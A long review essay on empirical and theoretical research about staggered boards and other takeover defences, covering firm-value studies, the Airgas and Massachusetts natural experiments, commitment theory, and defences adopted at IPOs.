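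They suggest that a staggered board makes a company's promises to these partners more believable. But in the 2014 draft, the gains were no smaller when the staggered board was in the bylaws, where shareholders could repeal it. They were also no smaller before 1985, when the Delaware Supreme Court first allowed boards to adopt poison pills without a shareholder vote and so made staggered boards much more powerful. Cremers, Litov and Sepe treat this as evidence against entrenchment, since stronger protection did not do more harm. It is also evidence against the commitment explanation, which implies that stronger protection should bring larger gains.

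### An average effect near zero

Amihud and colleagues tested both sides' results on up to 2,961 companies between 1990 and 2013. They used the logarithm of Q, so an estimate of −0.023 means that companies with staggered boards were worth about 2.3 percent less. These are their main estimates:

| Comparison | Years | Estimate | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across companies, with Bebchuk and Cohen's controls | 1991–2013 | −0.023 | Yes |
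| Across companies, with ten more controls | 1991–2013 | −0.015 | No |
| Across companies, also controlling for the other five provisions of the E-index | 1991–2013 | 0.000 | No |
| Within companies | 1991–2013 | +0.031 | Yes |
| Within companies | 1991–2002 | −0.021 | No |
| Within companies | 2003–2013 | +0.019 | No |

Even with Bebchuk and Cohen's own controls, the gap in value between companies with and without staggered boards is now a small fraction of 17 percent. This may be partly because using logarithms gives less weight to companies with extremely high values.

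The ten additional controls include sales growth, profit margins and liquid assets (cash and anything a company can quickly turn into cash). Companies with plenty of liquid assets tend to have a high Q and no staggered board. A regression that omits liquid assets will therefore wrongly attribute the low value of companies short of cash to staggered boards. The same is true of sales growth and profit margins. But these controls could also hide real harm. If protected managers let sales stagnate, comparing companies with equal sales growth leaves part of that harm out of the estimate.

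Amihud and colleagues then re-examined the positive result by splitting the 23-year period in two, which gave each company a separate constant for each half. A company's constant is supposed to capture what is permanent about it, and they doubted that much about a company stays the same for that long. The estimate was negative in the first half and positive in the second, but not statistically significant in either.

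Amihud and colleagues also used instrumental variables. An instrument affects whether a company has a staggered board but has no other influence on its value, so researchers can use it to isolate differences in board structure that don't themselves depend on value. Their instruments were incorporation in any of four states and the company's share returns over the previous three years. Staggered boards had no significant effect under either side's model. This result assumes that past returns have no separate connection with a company's present value. Amihud and colleagues found no such connection after controlling for other measures of performance, but the assumption is still demanding because share prices are so closely tied to company value.

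### The reply, and a problem with its simulation

Almost no companies changed their boards in the first half of the split, 1991 to 2002, so the fixed-effects method had too few changes to compare and could hardly have found an effect. This is the main objection Cremers, Sepe and Masconale raise in *Is the Staggered Board Debate Really Settled?*, and it is a good one. The split also discards information about changes near the dividing line. If a company destaggered in 2004, the second half contains only one earlier year to compare with the years after the change.

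Their own results depend on where the sample begins. With data up to 2015, starting in 1996 gives the estimate of 0.098. Starting in 2000 gives 0.067, which is still significant, but starting in 2001 or 2003 gives 0.051 or 0.024, neither of which is significant. The method that looks at changes in value around the event still showed a significant gain of 0.112 after three years, even with a start in 2003.

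To explain the difference, they measured each method's power, its chance of detecting a real effect. They created 10,000 artificial data sets resembling the real one for 1996 to 2015, assigned staggered boards to companies at random, and built in an effect of 0.098. The fixed-effects regression detected the effect in only 11 percent of the samples. The regression on changes detected it 77 percent of the time if the whole effect arrived at once, and 67 percent of the time over three years if it built up gradually. When they left the effect out, both methods gave false alarms at about the usual rate of 5 percent. They therefore argue that Amihud and colleagues used a method that was unlikely to detect an effect even if there was one.

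The simulation raises a problem for their own estimate, however. When the artificial data contained no effect, one sample in twenty gave a fixed-effects estimate of 0.139 or more, so chance could easily produce a figure of 0.098. Yet the real regression's margin of error appears to be less than half as wide as the simulation implies. If the simulation is right about the noise, the published gain of 0.098 is weak evidence. If the real regression is right instead, the fixed-effects method has much more than an 11 percent chance of detecting an effect, and its failure to find one after 2003 is stronger evidence that there was none.

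The regression on changes has its own weakness, which more statistical power would not fix. It covers the two or three years after a change, when a company that had sought protection at a low point would be recovering. Cremers, Litov and Sepe had tried to deal with this by matching each company that changed its board with a similar one that did not, and they found gains with all four matching methods they used. Matching rules out differences that show up in the accounts as the explanation, but not a turnaround plan known only to the directors.

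The Harvard campaign offered a way around the timing problem, because outsiders had prompted companies to destagger. Cremers and Sepe found that companies lost value after they destaggered at the campaign's request, while others that destaggered between 2012 and 2014 showed no significant change. Amihud and colleagues point out that the loss was confined to targets that spent heavily on research and development. Bebchuk and Cohen replied that the same results, properly read, gave some evidence that destaggering helps and none that it harms. Cremers and Sepe (2017) rejected that reading in *Board Declassification Activism*. The campaign's targets were also far from random, since its organisers chose them from among the largest US companies.

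### The Airgas rulings

A natural experiment is an event outside companies' control that affects some of them but not others. It avoids the problem that Coates saw in event studies. Share prices tend to rise when companies destagger voluntarily, but investors may be responding to what the decision reveals about the directors' expectations.

In 2010, the industrial gas company Air Products was trying to buy its rival Airgas, whose board had refused every offer. The board had nine directors in three classes. At the annual meeting in September, Air Products won the three open seats. It also got shareholders to approve a bylaw moving the next annual meeting to January 2011, only four months later, when Air Products could compete for three more seats. The Delaware Chancery Court upheld the bylaw on October 8, but the Delaware Supreme Court struck it down on November 23. Airgas shares fell from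 $66.20 to $62.00 on the afternoon of the second ruling, so investors had not fully expected it.

The first ruling also weakened staggered boards at some other Delaware companies, depending on when they held their annual meetings. A company that met in September could now face a second election in January, but moving a February meeting to January would make almost no difference. Companies had mostly set these dates years earlier, when they chose their accounting year, and before Airgas nobody thought the dates had anything to do with takeovers.

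In *How Do Staggered Boards Affect Shareholder Value?*, Cohen and Wang (2014) compared two groups of companies with staggered boards: 77 that held annual meetings in September or later and 62 that held them in March or earlier. They measured risk-adjusted share returns over two trading days around each ruling and reversed the sign for the second ruling because it undid the first. If staggered boards lower value, the late-meeting companies should have gained in October and lost in November.

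The late-meeting companies did do better, but only by 0.76 percentage points on average, or 0.96 when Cohen and Wang compared companies within the same industry. Both figures were significant only at the 10 percent level. Among companies without staggered boards, the date of the meeting made no significant difference. Fewer than 1 percent of ordinary pairs of dates in early 2010 produced swings as large and in the same directions as those that followed the two rulings. Cohen and Wang think the true effect of a staggered board is larger than their estimates, because investors had partly anticipated both rulings and the bylaw only shortened the delay.

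Amihud and Stoyanov (2017), in *Do staggered boards harm shareholders?*, found that the result depended on a handful of companies. It was no longer significant without a few penny stocks, companies worth less than $10 million, or shares that did not trade on an exchange. They also found no significant effect in another sample. In a summary of the study, Amihud concedes that the rulings may have been a poor experiment or the test too weak to detect an effect.

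Cohen and Wang (2017) defended their result in *Reexamining Staggered Boards and Shareholder Value*. They argued that the excluded companies happened to have extreme returns in one direction, so dropping them biased the comparison. When they removed extreme returns from both ends, the effect was significant again. It also remained significant when they left out every company worth less than $500 million, or less than $1 billion, which is evidence against the idea that tiny companies had driven it. The result also held when they widened the affected group to include companies that the rulings affected less.

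The estimates from the original sample mostly kept the same sign throughout this exchange, but their statistical significance depended on which companies were included, as is normal for a study with 139 companies and two events. The evidence leans towards a small negative effect on firm value, at least as investors judged it in late 2010. But Amihud and colleagues cite a 2011 study by David Larcker and two co-authors, which found that when legislators proposed to ban staggered boards, the share prices of companies that had them fell relative to others. The two results are hard to reconcile unless investors were reacting to other parts of the bill or thought that the effect of a staggered board depended on the company.

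### The Massachusetts law

In 1990, a British company, BTR, made a hostile bid for Norton, a Massachusetts manufacturer. The state legislature responded with a statute that staggered the board of every public company incorporated in Massachusetts. Directors could opt out, but they could opt back in whenever they liked.

Daines and colleagues compared the companies that acquired a staggered board in this way with similar companies in other states, from 1984 to 2004. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from another:

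Effect = (Q after − Q before, in Massachusetts) − (Q after − Q before, elsewhere)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a rising stock market. In the 2017 working paper, the estimated effect is a 15.9 percent increase in Tobin's Q, about as large as the decrease Bebchuk and Cohen had found.

The method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law. Daines and colleagues found no sign that the groups were diverging before 1990. They also checked Massachusetts companies that already had staggered boards, for which the law changed little. If the local economy had caused the increase, these companies should have gained too, but they did not.

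The gains were concentrated among young companies and those that invested in research and development. They were strongest at companies that stock analysts followed, which fits the idea that managers had previously felt pressure to produce quick results. Research and capital spending rose at such companies after the law, and relatively young companies became more likely to obtain patents. Daines and colleagues also report better patents and higher profits in the abstract of the final version, published in 2021. Cremers, Litov and Sepe had separately found that Massachusetts companies gained more than similar companies elsewhere.

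Investors at the time did not foresee this. An earlier study by L. Mick Swartz, which Amihud and colleagues summarise, found no significant reaction among companies without a staggered board when legislators introduced the bill or when they passed it. Companies that had no other takeover defences in their charters lost 16 percent. Investors may have misjudged the law, especially if its benefits took years to appear, or the later gains may have had another cause. The period includes the technology boom, which favoured young, research-heavy companies, and the comparison depends on how much the matched companies elsewhere also benefited from it.

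Daines and colleagues caution that their experiment provides no causal evidence that staggered boards benefit the typical large company. The companies that the law affected were smaller, younger and less profitable than those in the usual data. In the IRRC data, they found that staggered boards were associated with lower value at large, mature companies and with higher value at young ones that outsiders found hard to assess.

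Many economists also used other states' antitakeover laws as natural experiments. The most popular were business-combination statutes, which make a hostile buyer wait years before it can merge with its target. In *The Law and Finance of Antitakeover Statutes* (2016), the law professors Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan argued that these statutes could have had little effect, because a board with a poison pill can already stop the purchase, so earlier studies had probably measured something else. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry, in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (2018), argued that a statute's effect depended on the state's other laws, recent court decisions and the defences a company already had. They added that some companies had lobbied for the laws that protected them, so those laws were not imposed from outside. After they accounted for these factors, the conclusions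 of nine earlier studies changed substantially. Catan and Kahan's objection is weaker against the Massachusetts evidence, because a staggered board makes a pill more effective. Karpoff and Wittry's point about lobbying applies most clearly to Norton, whose troubles led to the Massachusetts law.

### The average company and the exceptions

The estimate that staggered boards lower the average company's value by 17 percent is no longer credible. With more companies, more years and the same controls, the gap in value shrinks to about 2 percent, and companies with low values were more likely to adopt staggered boards in the first place. A finding of no significant effect still leaves room for an effect. In Amihud and colleagues' comparison across companies with the ten extra controls, the margin of error runs from a loss of about 3.5 percent to a gain of about 0.5 percent. In their comparison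 within companies over the whole period, it runs from roughly zero to a gain of 6 percent. The average effect is probably within a few percent of zero, and nobody has established whether it is positive or negative.

The evidence that the effect varies by company is somewhat better, because several study designs agree on who benefits. Companies that invest heavily in research gained from staggered boards in the long-run comparisons and in Massachusetts, and they were the ones that lost value when the Harvard project persuaded companies to destagger. Charles Wang co-wrote both the Airgas and Massachusetts studies, so the opposite findings do not simply reflect two camps of researchers.

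It is not clear, though, which companies staggered boards help and which they hurt. Size alone does not explain the difference. The companies that gained in Massachusetts were small, but *Staggered Boards and the Wealth of Shareholders* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang 2011), an earlier version of the Airgas study, found that the harm was greatest at small companies, underperforming companies, and companies in industries with many takeovers. Amihud suggests that staggered boards help well-managed companies and hurt badly managed ones. That is plausible, but of limited use to an investor who must decide in advance whether a company is well managed, since directors who ask for protection will always say that it is.

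Both sides nevertheless drew general rules from their results. The Harvard project sought annual elections across the S&P 500. Cremers and Sepe proposed that every public company have a staggered board unless its directors proposed dropping it and holders of two-thirds of the shares agreed. Shareholders could no longer propose the change themselves, so the law would entrench the staggered board as well as the directors on it. The evidence supports neither rule. It best supports leaving the choice to each company, and taking a request for protection more seriously when the company's main projects will take years to pay off and outsiders cannot easily judge them in the meantime.

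## Shareholders who bind themselves: the case for commitment and the replies

If no single rule about staggered boards suits every company, each company has to choose, and sometimes its shareholders choose to protect the board against themselves. Kahan and Rock argued in *Corporate Constitutionalism* (2003) that this can be sensible. They describe a takeover defence in the charter as a "pre-commitment", in which shareholders give up a later choice because they expect to do better as a group without it.

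Kahan and Rock compare the charter to a political constitution. Shareholders consent to its provisions by voting for them or by buying shares when the company goes public, and courts and legislators should normally respect that consent. Two older camps disagreed. One wanted boards to be able to veto any sale, because it thought shareholders were badly placed to judge it. The other wanted shareholders to decide on each bid, because directors have an interest in keeping their jobs. Kahan and Rock complain that neither camp trusted shareholders much, since each asked lawmakers to step in when shareholders had chosen the other camp's rule.

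### Bargaining power in a sale

Kahan and Rock think that writers on takeovers had neglected the seller's strategy. A good seller knows the lowest price worth taking, but she also has a strategy, which may mean waiting for a better year, finding a rival buyer or bluffing about how willing she is to sell. Thousands of scattered shareholders can each decide whether an offer beats the value of their shares, but they cannot coordinate a bluff.

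Suppose a company's shares are worth $60 if it stays independent and $100 to a particular bidder. If the bidder offers $70, each shareholder will sell because that is more than $60. The bidder expects this, so it has no reason to offer more unless a rival appears. A board that can refuse the offer can hold out for $90, but only if shareholders cannot quickly overrule it. Otherwise the bidder will wait for them to do so.

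Kahan and Rock's example is Neutrogena, a soap maker that put itself up for sale in 1991, when its shares traded at around $20. The chief executive, Lloyd Cotsen, was disappointed by the interest and withdrew the company from sale. Three years later Johnson & Johnson paid $35.25 a share. The example shows that waiting can earn shareholders more, but Cotsen was also the controlling shareholder, so he was risking his own money and didn't need a staggered board to refuse a sale. Directors who own few shares might refuse the same offer to keep their posts, and some companies never get a better one.

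In hostile bids from 1996 to 2000, an effective staggered board reduced the share of targets that were sold from 66 to 39 percent. To make up for the lost sales, a protected board would have to gain shareholders roughly 70 percent more per completed sale. For example, if shareholders of an unprotected target gain $15 a share when it is sold, their average gain across all targets, including those not sold, is $9.90. Shareholders of protected targets would need a gain of about $25 per completed sale to match that. Counting later sales at better prices, like Neutrogena's, would lower the required gain, and counting bids that the defence deterred would raise it.

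### Protecting projects that take years

A takeover defence could also be useful when nobody is bidding. Stein (1988), in *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia*, examined the common complaint that the threat of a takeover makes managers sacrifice the future for current profits. He assumed that shareholders know less than managers do, so when earnings dip for a good reason, the shares may become undervalued and a bidder may buy the company for less than it is worth.

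Suppose a company is worth $100 a share, partly because of a project that will depress earnings for three years. Shareholders see the earnings but cannot see how well the project is going, so the price falls to $70. A bidder who guesses the company's true value offers $80, and the shareholders accept, losing $20 a share. The managers could have prevented this by cancelling the project, which would have brought both the value and the price to $90 a share. A loyal manager would therefore cancel it, even though this wastes $10 a share. A takeover defence that removed the threat would let the managers finish the project and shareholders keep the full $100.

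According to Stein, how much this matters depends on shareholders' beliefs and how much inside information bidders have, among other things. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that the waste can continue even when investors see through it. In his model, investors correctly expect every company to inflate its earnings by skipping good investments, and they discount the reported figures accordingly. A manager who refused to inflate would see the same discount applied to honest figures, so nobody refuses. But the model covers any manager who cares about the current share price, and a staggered board removes only one reason to care. A chief executive whose bonus depends on this year's price will still want it high.

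Cremers and Sepe (2016), in *The Shareholder Value of Empowered Boards*, argue that shareholders would gain if they could promise to wait for slow projects, but that they cannot make this promise believable. They treat the relationship between shareholders and managers as a long contract that shareholders can renegotiate at any time by voting directors out or selling their shares. When results are poor, shareholders cannot tell a slow project from a badly run one, and managers know that shareholders may not wait. Cremers and Sepe call this the "limited-commitment problem". A staggered board makes the promise more believable because shareholders need longer to vote the directors out.

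The theory implies that directors need protection most when they are new and know things that investors don't yet know. Staggering the board is poorly targeted for that purpose, since it gives a board the same extra delay in its tenth year as in its first.

### What shareholders' own mistakes cost

Jensen and Meckling counted the losses that managers impose on investors. *Principal Costs* (Goshen and Squire 2017) adds the losses that investors cause when they exercise control themselves. It divides both kinds of loss by whether the cause is an honest mistake or self-interest. The examples in the table are illustrations.

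| Who exercises control | Honest mistakes | Self-interest |
|---|---|---|
| Investors ("principal costs") | Firing a good manager after one bad year | A large investor pushing for a deal that suits only itself |
| Managers ("agent costs") | Launching a product that nobody wants | Shirking, or buying companies to run a bigger empire |

Their own example is about Mark, who has money but knows little about shares, and Peggy, an expert he hires to manage his portfolio. Mark keeps the right to fire her. After a poor stretch, Peggy tells him the results are temporary. Mark hired her because he cannot judge shares himself, so he cannot tell whether to believe her. He may keep her when she is incompetent or fire her when she is brilliant. He may also demand so many reports that she has less time for the work. Peggy can foresee this, so she may buy shares that are easy to explain to Mark instead of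 better ones.

If Mark limits his right to fire Peggy, he will make fewer of these mistakes but give her more room to be lazy. Any shift of control trades one kind of cost for the other, and Goshen and Squire argue that the best balance depends on the business and its people. They point out that investors in private equity funds commit their money for at least ten years and typically have no right to replace the managers. Those investors are hard to dismiss as naive, so their choice is good evidence that people sometimes willingly limit their own control.

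If companies choose roughly the right balance, a well-designed study should find no consistent link between any one defence and firm value. The near-zero average for staggered boards is consistent with this. But the average would also be near zero if companies that chose badly offset those that chose well, and the managers who help make the choice have a personal stake in it.

Shareholders may also be making fewer mistakes than they used to. *The Death of Corporate Law* argues that as shareholders become more competent, agency costs fall and companies rely less on courts. Competent shareholders should also be better at telling a slow project from a bad one, which would weaken the reason for binding them.

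### Does it matter who agreed to the defence?

If self-binding creates value, defences that shareholders approved should do better than defences that boards adopted alone. Cremers, Masconale and Sepe (2016) tested this in *Commitment and Entrenchment in Corporate Governance* by splitting the six provisions of the E-index into two groups. Their data cover 2,186 large US companies from 1978 to 2008.

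They first repeated the comparison across companies and, like Bebchuk and colleagues, found that a higher E-index score went with a lower Tobin's Q. When they compared each company with itself over time, the link shrank from −0.045 to −0.014 per point and was no longer significant. Some of the six provisions went with a higher Q and others with a lower one. The table gives the within-company estimates from a regression that includes all six at once. The average Q in the sample was 1.69.

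| Provision | Who must agree, according to Cremers and colleagues | Change in Q | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered board | Board and shareholders | +0.120 | Yes |
| Supermajority for charter changes | Board and shareholders | +0.074 | No |
| Supermajority for mergers | Board and shareholders | +0.012 | No |
| Poison pill | Board alone | −0.038 | No |
| Supermajority for bylaw changes | Board alone | −0.063 | No |
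| Golden parachute | Board alone | −0.061 | Yes |

Cremers and colleagues then gave each company two scores. The commitment index covers the three provisions that need shareholder approval, and the incumbent index covers the three that do not. An extra point on the commitment index was associated with a Q about 3 percent higher, and an extra point on the incumbent index with a Q about 2.6 percent lower, both statistically significant. They conclude that shareholders gain from limits they have agreed to and lose from limits that directors impose on them.

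All six estimates have the sign the theory predicts, but most are too imprecise to be strong evidence. The significance column uses clustered errors, which account for how little a company's figures change from year to year. Five of the six estimates would be significant if each year counted as independent evidence, which is the standard used for the stars in the paper's own table for the separate provisions. With clustered errors, which Cremers and colleagues themselves call more appropriate, each group's result depends heavily on one provision, the staggered board in one group and the golden parachute in the other. Only 3 to 9 percent of companies had a charter supermajority in any year, too few to support much of a conclusion about that provision. Cremers and colleagues reply that the results do not come only from the common provisions, since charter supermajorities were also associated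 with higher value, mainly at companies without a staggered board.

The timing is harder to explain. From 1978 to 1993, neither index had a detectable link with firm value. The gain from the commitment index appears only from 1994 to 2008, when it was 0.095 per point. But most companies that adopted staggered boards did so before 1990, and many dropped them after 2003. So the paper finds no gain while shareholders were mostly making these commitments, only later, when the main change was that they were undoing them.

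Cremers and colleagues' explanation is that until the mid-1990s, boards had enough authority to ignore impatient shareholders, so formal commitments added little. Commitments became valuable once large institutional investors grew more powerful. That is possible, but the same investors were probably also becoming better informed, which by Goshen and Squire's reasoning should have made binding them less useful.

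Splitting provisions by who adopts them creates a further problem. A board in a crisis can adopt a pill at once, while a charter amendment takes months and a shareholder vote. If companies tend to adopt pills after their value has fallen, as Klausner reports, the board-adopted group would look bad even if its provisions did nothing. Comparing a company with itself over time does not remove this bias, because the crisis and the pill occur together. The pill variable also misses "shadow" pills, as Cremers and colleagues acknowledge.

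It is not always clear which group a provision belongs in, either. Cremers and colleagues count bylaw supermajorities as unilateral because directors can usually amend the bylaws alone, and a threshold of up to 95 percent then stops shareholders from reversing the changes. That describes the rule's effect but does not establish who agreed to it. The Massachusetts law that Daines and colleagues studied raises a larger doubt about consent, because it was passed without asking shareholders. If their finding is right, shareholders did not have to agree to the delay for it to help those companies.

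### The case against binding

People who write a rule know less than the people who will live under it. Shareholders who approved staggered boards before 1985, for example, could not have known how much the poison pill would strengthen those boards.

Kahan and Rock take this as the hard case for their own theory. If courts released shareholders whenever a commitment turned out badly, nobody would rely on commitments, and the gains from making them would vanish. They therefore reject a wholesale rescue by judges, but see a plausible case for a narrow one by the legislature, designed to keep transaction costs low and preserve as much of the value of commitment as possible. A statute might give shareholders of companies that staggered their boards before 1985 a single vote on whether to keep the staggered board. That would correct one identifiable surprise without encouraging every disappointed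 investor to ask for release. Kahan and Rock treat careless drafting as a separate case, in which a board has left a loophole in its defences and tries to close it after a bidder arrives.

Legislatures can also loosen commitments that nobody regrets. Kahan and Rock (2026), in *The New Political Economy of Delaware Corporate Lawmaking*, describe a breakdown in 2024 and 2025 of Delaware's traditional way of making corporate law. They attribute it partly to companies with a controlling shareholder, which can credibly threaten to move to another state. A promise in a Delaware charter holds only as far as the state's statute allows, and some of the people such promises restrain now have influence over that statute.

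Another objection is that the people who do the binding may be serving themselves. Directors propose charter amendments and gain when shareholders cannot remove them. Zeng (2019), in *The Calculus of Shareholders' Consent*, discusses the "opportunistic amendment problem", in which insiders change the charter after investors have put their money in. Shareholder approval is supposed to prevent this, but studying a proposal takes each shareholder time and the benefit is shared among all of them, so many do not bother. Insiders can also pressure shareholders to approve, for example by attaching an unwelcome amendment to a payment that shareholders want. Kahan and Rock (2025), in *Bundling in Shareholder Voting on Cleansing Acts*, recall that scholars once thought insiders could win approval even for amendments that made shareholders poorer. They add that shareholders have since become more concentrated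 and more willing to ignore the board's advice. A vote today is therefore better evidence of consent than a vote in 1985, when shareholders were agreeing to many of the staggered boards in these studies.

Successors also have to answer for a choice they did not make. Founders who bind a company collect the benefit when they sell their shares. Later buyers have little ground to complain about costs that the share price already reflected. But the price cannot reflect a change that nobody foresees, and whoever owns the shares when that change comes bears the loss. Future directors will have to enforce the rule and defend it in public, even if none of them would have written it.

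Boards often bind their successors. A thirty-year lease, for example, commits directors who will take office decades after it is signed. A company that regrets a lease can pay the landlord to end it, but with a charter clause there may be nobody to pay. Removing the clause requires a vote, and a high threshold lets a minority hold out for something in return. Zeng points out that a unanimity rule in a public company would in effect require the consent of everyone in the world, since anyone could buy one share and vote no.

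A company runs a greater risk of being stuck with a mistake when its charter entrenches a policy than when it protects the board, because a protected board can still change its mind.

### Bebchuk's challenge and the answer

Bebchuk (2013), in *The Myth that Insulating Boards Serves Long-Term Value*, disputes the premise that boards manage better for the long term when they are insulated from shareholders. Even if markets misprice shares and some investors are impatient, he argues, it does not follow that insulation helps in the long run, because it has long-run costs too.

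Bebchuk separates the effects of what activist investors do from the effects of fearing what they might do. Activists may sometimes push for steps that raise the share price now but do harm later. They have at least as clear an interest in steps that are good both now and later, so the overall effect depends on how common each kind is and how much each matters. Fear of activists may likewise lead some managers to cut worthwhile projects, but it also discourages shirking and empire-building, and money that managers waste is lost in the long term as well as the short. Bebchuk accuses the other side of treating an empirical question as though theory had already settled it, and he reads the evidence as showing that current levels of protection have a negative overall effect.

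Part of that evidence concerns hedge funds. Bebchuk and two colleagues found no sign that gains from activist campaigns reversed over the following five years, according to aiCIO's *Harvard Study* (2013). Other studies challenge the view that activism raises long-term value, and *Activist Hedge Funds and the Corporation* (Cremers, Masconale and Sepe, 2016) calls the matter controversial. Even if Bebchuk is right about the campaigns, studying them reveals little about companies that avoided one because their managers had already cut the research budget.

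Leo Strine, then chief justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, replied in *Can We Do Better by Ordinary Investors?* (2014) that Bebchuk's term for his opponents, "insulation advocates", was a straw man. Cremers and Sepe gave a fuller answer. Bebchuk had told his critics to find flaws in the existing research and produce better research, and Cremers and Sepe responded with the long-run data on staggered boards and used the limited-commitment problem to explain the gains.

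The defenders of commitment had a good case on reverse causation, but their evidence for gains proved weaker. Neither side has shown that protection generally helps or harms.

The theory is also awkward because it assumes share prices are unreliable but relies on a rise in share prices as proof that protection works. Cremers and Sepe respond that prices can mislead in the short term and still track value over several years, so researchers should trust long comparisons over studies of a few days' trading. That is reasonable, but it leaves few ways to check the theory against the market's first reaction to a defence.

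Investors' behaviour is ambiguous in the same way. Bebchuk argues that well-informed investors act as if shareholder power does no long-term harm, and shareholders have usually voted for resolutions against staggered boards. This suggests that they don't think binding makes them richer. But the commitment theory also predicts such votes, since people who have bound themselves will often want to be released once the commitment constrains them. On this reading, however, no vote could count as evidence against a commitment.

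### Putting numbers on the trade-off

Suppose it is worth 10 to a company to have others believe its promise, and being stuck with a rule that turns out wrong costs 30. If p is the chance that the rule turns out wrong, the expected value of binding is:

10 − 30p

Binding is worthwhile if p is below one third. This assumes that the company receives the 10 early, for example because an investor trusts the promise and puts money in, and keeps it even if the rule later proves wrong. If the company received the 10 only when the rule stayed right, the value would be 10(1 − p) − 30p and the threshold would fall to one quarter.

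A procedure for amending the rule reduces the harm from a bad rule, because the company can correct it. It also reduces the gain from a good one, because other people know that the company might drop it. Zeng describes this as a trade-off between adaptation and commitment, and notes that legal systems balance the two differently. In the United Kingdom, shareholders can amend a charter without the board's approval but need three quarters of the votes. In Delaware, a simple majority is enough, but only the board can propose the change.

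The figures below are invented, except for the first row, which repeats the example. The slow route requires two shareholder votes a year apart, and shareholders can start it themselves.

| How the company can change the rule | Gain | Cost if wrong | Binding pays if p is below | Value at p = 5% | Value at p = 20% | Value at p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot | 10 | 30 | 33% | 8.5 | 4.0 | −5.0 |
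| Slow route | 8 | 12 | 67% | 7.4 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Board decides alone | 2 | 2 | 100% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Only the board can propose, shareholders then vote | 4 | 24 | 17% | 2.8 | −0.8 | −8.0 |

The threshold is the gain divided by the cost of error, so an amendment route raises it only if it cuts that cost by a larger proportion than the gain. The slow route cuts the gain by a fifth and the cost by three fifths, which doubles the threshold. The slow route is better than permanent binding whenever p is above one ninth. Permanent binding is still better for a rule that is almost certain to stay right.

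A high threshold does not by itself make a good rule. When the board can decide alone, binding is worthwhile at almost any chance of error, but the gain is never more than 2, because hardly anyone believes a promise that the board can cancel at its next meeting.

The last row shows how an amendment route can be worse than having none. If only directors can propose a change, they may try to repeal a good rule that has become inconvenient, so others trust it less. They may also keep a bad rule that suits them, so much of the harm remains. This happened to shareholders with pre-1985 staggered boards, who could not abolish them unless the directors proposed it. These numbers reflect a pessimistic view of directors, and the results could be better with active courts or large investors. Even so, who can propose an amendment may matter as much as how many votes it needs.

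A permanent rule also becomes more likely to be wrong over time. If each year brings a 5 percent chance that events will make it wrong, the cumulative chance of error passes one third in the eighth year, and the company would have done better not to bind itself for that long. With the slow route, this point comes in the twenty-second year. A rule that expires after five years keeps the chance of error at about 23 percent, but a partner who needs ten years of reassurance will not pay much for it.

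## Defences adopted when a company goes public, and how they age

Many companies already have takeover defences when they first sell shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO). This is odd by Jensen and Meckling's reasoning, because the founders and early investors who write the charter pay for any harmful terms through a lower share price. Klausner (2003), in *Institutional Shareholders, Private Equity, and Antitakeover Protection at the IPO Stage*, recalls that academics took for granted that IPO charters contained no defences. But Daines and Klausner (2001), in *Do IPO Charters Maximize Firm Value?*, found that defences were common in a sample of these charters.

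### Why sellers accept a lower price

Daines and Klausner found that neither bargaining power nor the protection of slow projects explained these defences. Defences meant to protect projects that outsiders cannot judge should be most common where managers' performance is hard to observe. Companies instead used them where takeovers were most likely and performance was easiest to observe, which is where a poor manager has most to fear. A simple explanation based on self-interest did not fit perfectly either, because the use of defences was unrelated to a proxy for the private benefits of control, meaning gains that a controller does not share with other shareholders.

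Field and Karpoff (2002), in *Takeover Defenses of IPO Firms*, question whether the people who choose a company's charter bear its cost. A chief executive who owns 2 percent of a company loses only $200,000 if a defence lowers its value by $10 million, and she may value a safer job more than that. Field and Karpoff found that managers with high pay, few shares and weak oversight from other shareholders were more likely to adopt defences. The defences made a later sale less likely, and companies that did sell got no better price, which is evidence against the idea that defences make up for their cost by increasing bargaining power.

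This explanation leaves out the venture capital and buyout funds that own much of a company before its IPO and could insist on a different charter. Klausner suggests they do not insist because they need a reputation for treating successful managers well. A fund that fought a founder over takeover defences might get a slightly better price for one company but lose the next promising founder to a rival fund. He calls the result "privately rational but socially inefficient".

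Klausner also points out that venture and buyout funds get their money from the same institutions that campaign against defences elsewhere. Between 1987 and 2002, average support for shareholder proposals to abolish staggered boards rose from 17.5 to 61.6 percent. Over the same years, thousands of companies, hundreds of them backed by these funds, went public with the defences that institutions were voting against.

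### Defences as a guarantee to business partners

Karpoff later helped develop a more favourable explanation. In *The bonding hypothesis of takeover defenses*, Johnson, Karpoff and Yi (2015) argue that a defence can act as a bond, or guarantee, to a company's business partners. For example, a small company might make a sensor for one carmaker. The carmaker must redesign its braking system to use the sensor, and that work is useless with any other supplier's part. Once the carmaker depends on the sensor, a new owner could discontinue it or raise its price, which economists call hold-up. A takeover defence makes a change of owner less likely, so the carmaker is more willing to do the redesign and become a customer.

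Johnson and colleagues found that companies going public had more defences when they had important business relationships to protect, and that those relationships lasted longer at companies with more defences. Companies with more defences also had higher firm value, but this could be because companies with loyal customers are better companies. To address this, the researchers used a company's law firm and whether the company was based in California as instruments, since lawyers have habits about which defences they put in a charter. The law firm is a reasonable choice, but California is less convincing because investors may value companies there differently for reasons unrelated to their charters.

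Even if the hypothesis is right, the guarantee protects the carmaker from a new owner but not from the existing directors. The charter doesn't mention the sensor, so the directors can drop it whenever they like, and the carmaker has to trust them not to.

### A benefit that becomes a cost

*The Lifecycle Effects of Corporate Takeover Defenses* (Johnson, Karpoff and Yi, 2021) follows 2,283 companies that went public in the United States between 1997 and 2011, until 2014 at the latest. Its data on the six provisions of the E-index come from the companies' own filings, which avoids the errors in commercial databases. On average, a company had 2.4 of the six provisions at its IPO.

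The table shows how much higher or lower Tobin's Q was for each extra provision. The first column of estimates uses all companies and controls for size, ownership and industry, among other things. The second is a simple comparison among the 544 companies that survived at least ten years.

| Time since the IPO | All companies | Companies that survived ten years |
|---|---|---|
| At the IPO | +0.283 | +0.430 |
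| Four years | Not significant | Near zero |
| Ten years (or more, for all companies) | −0.173 | −0.380 |

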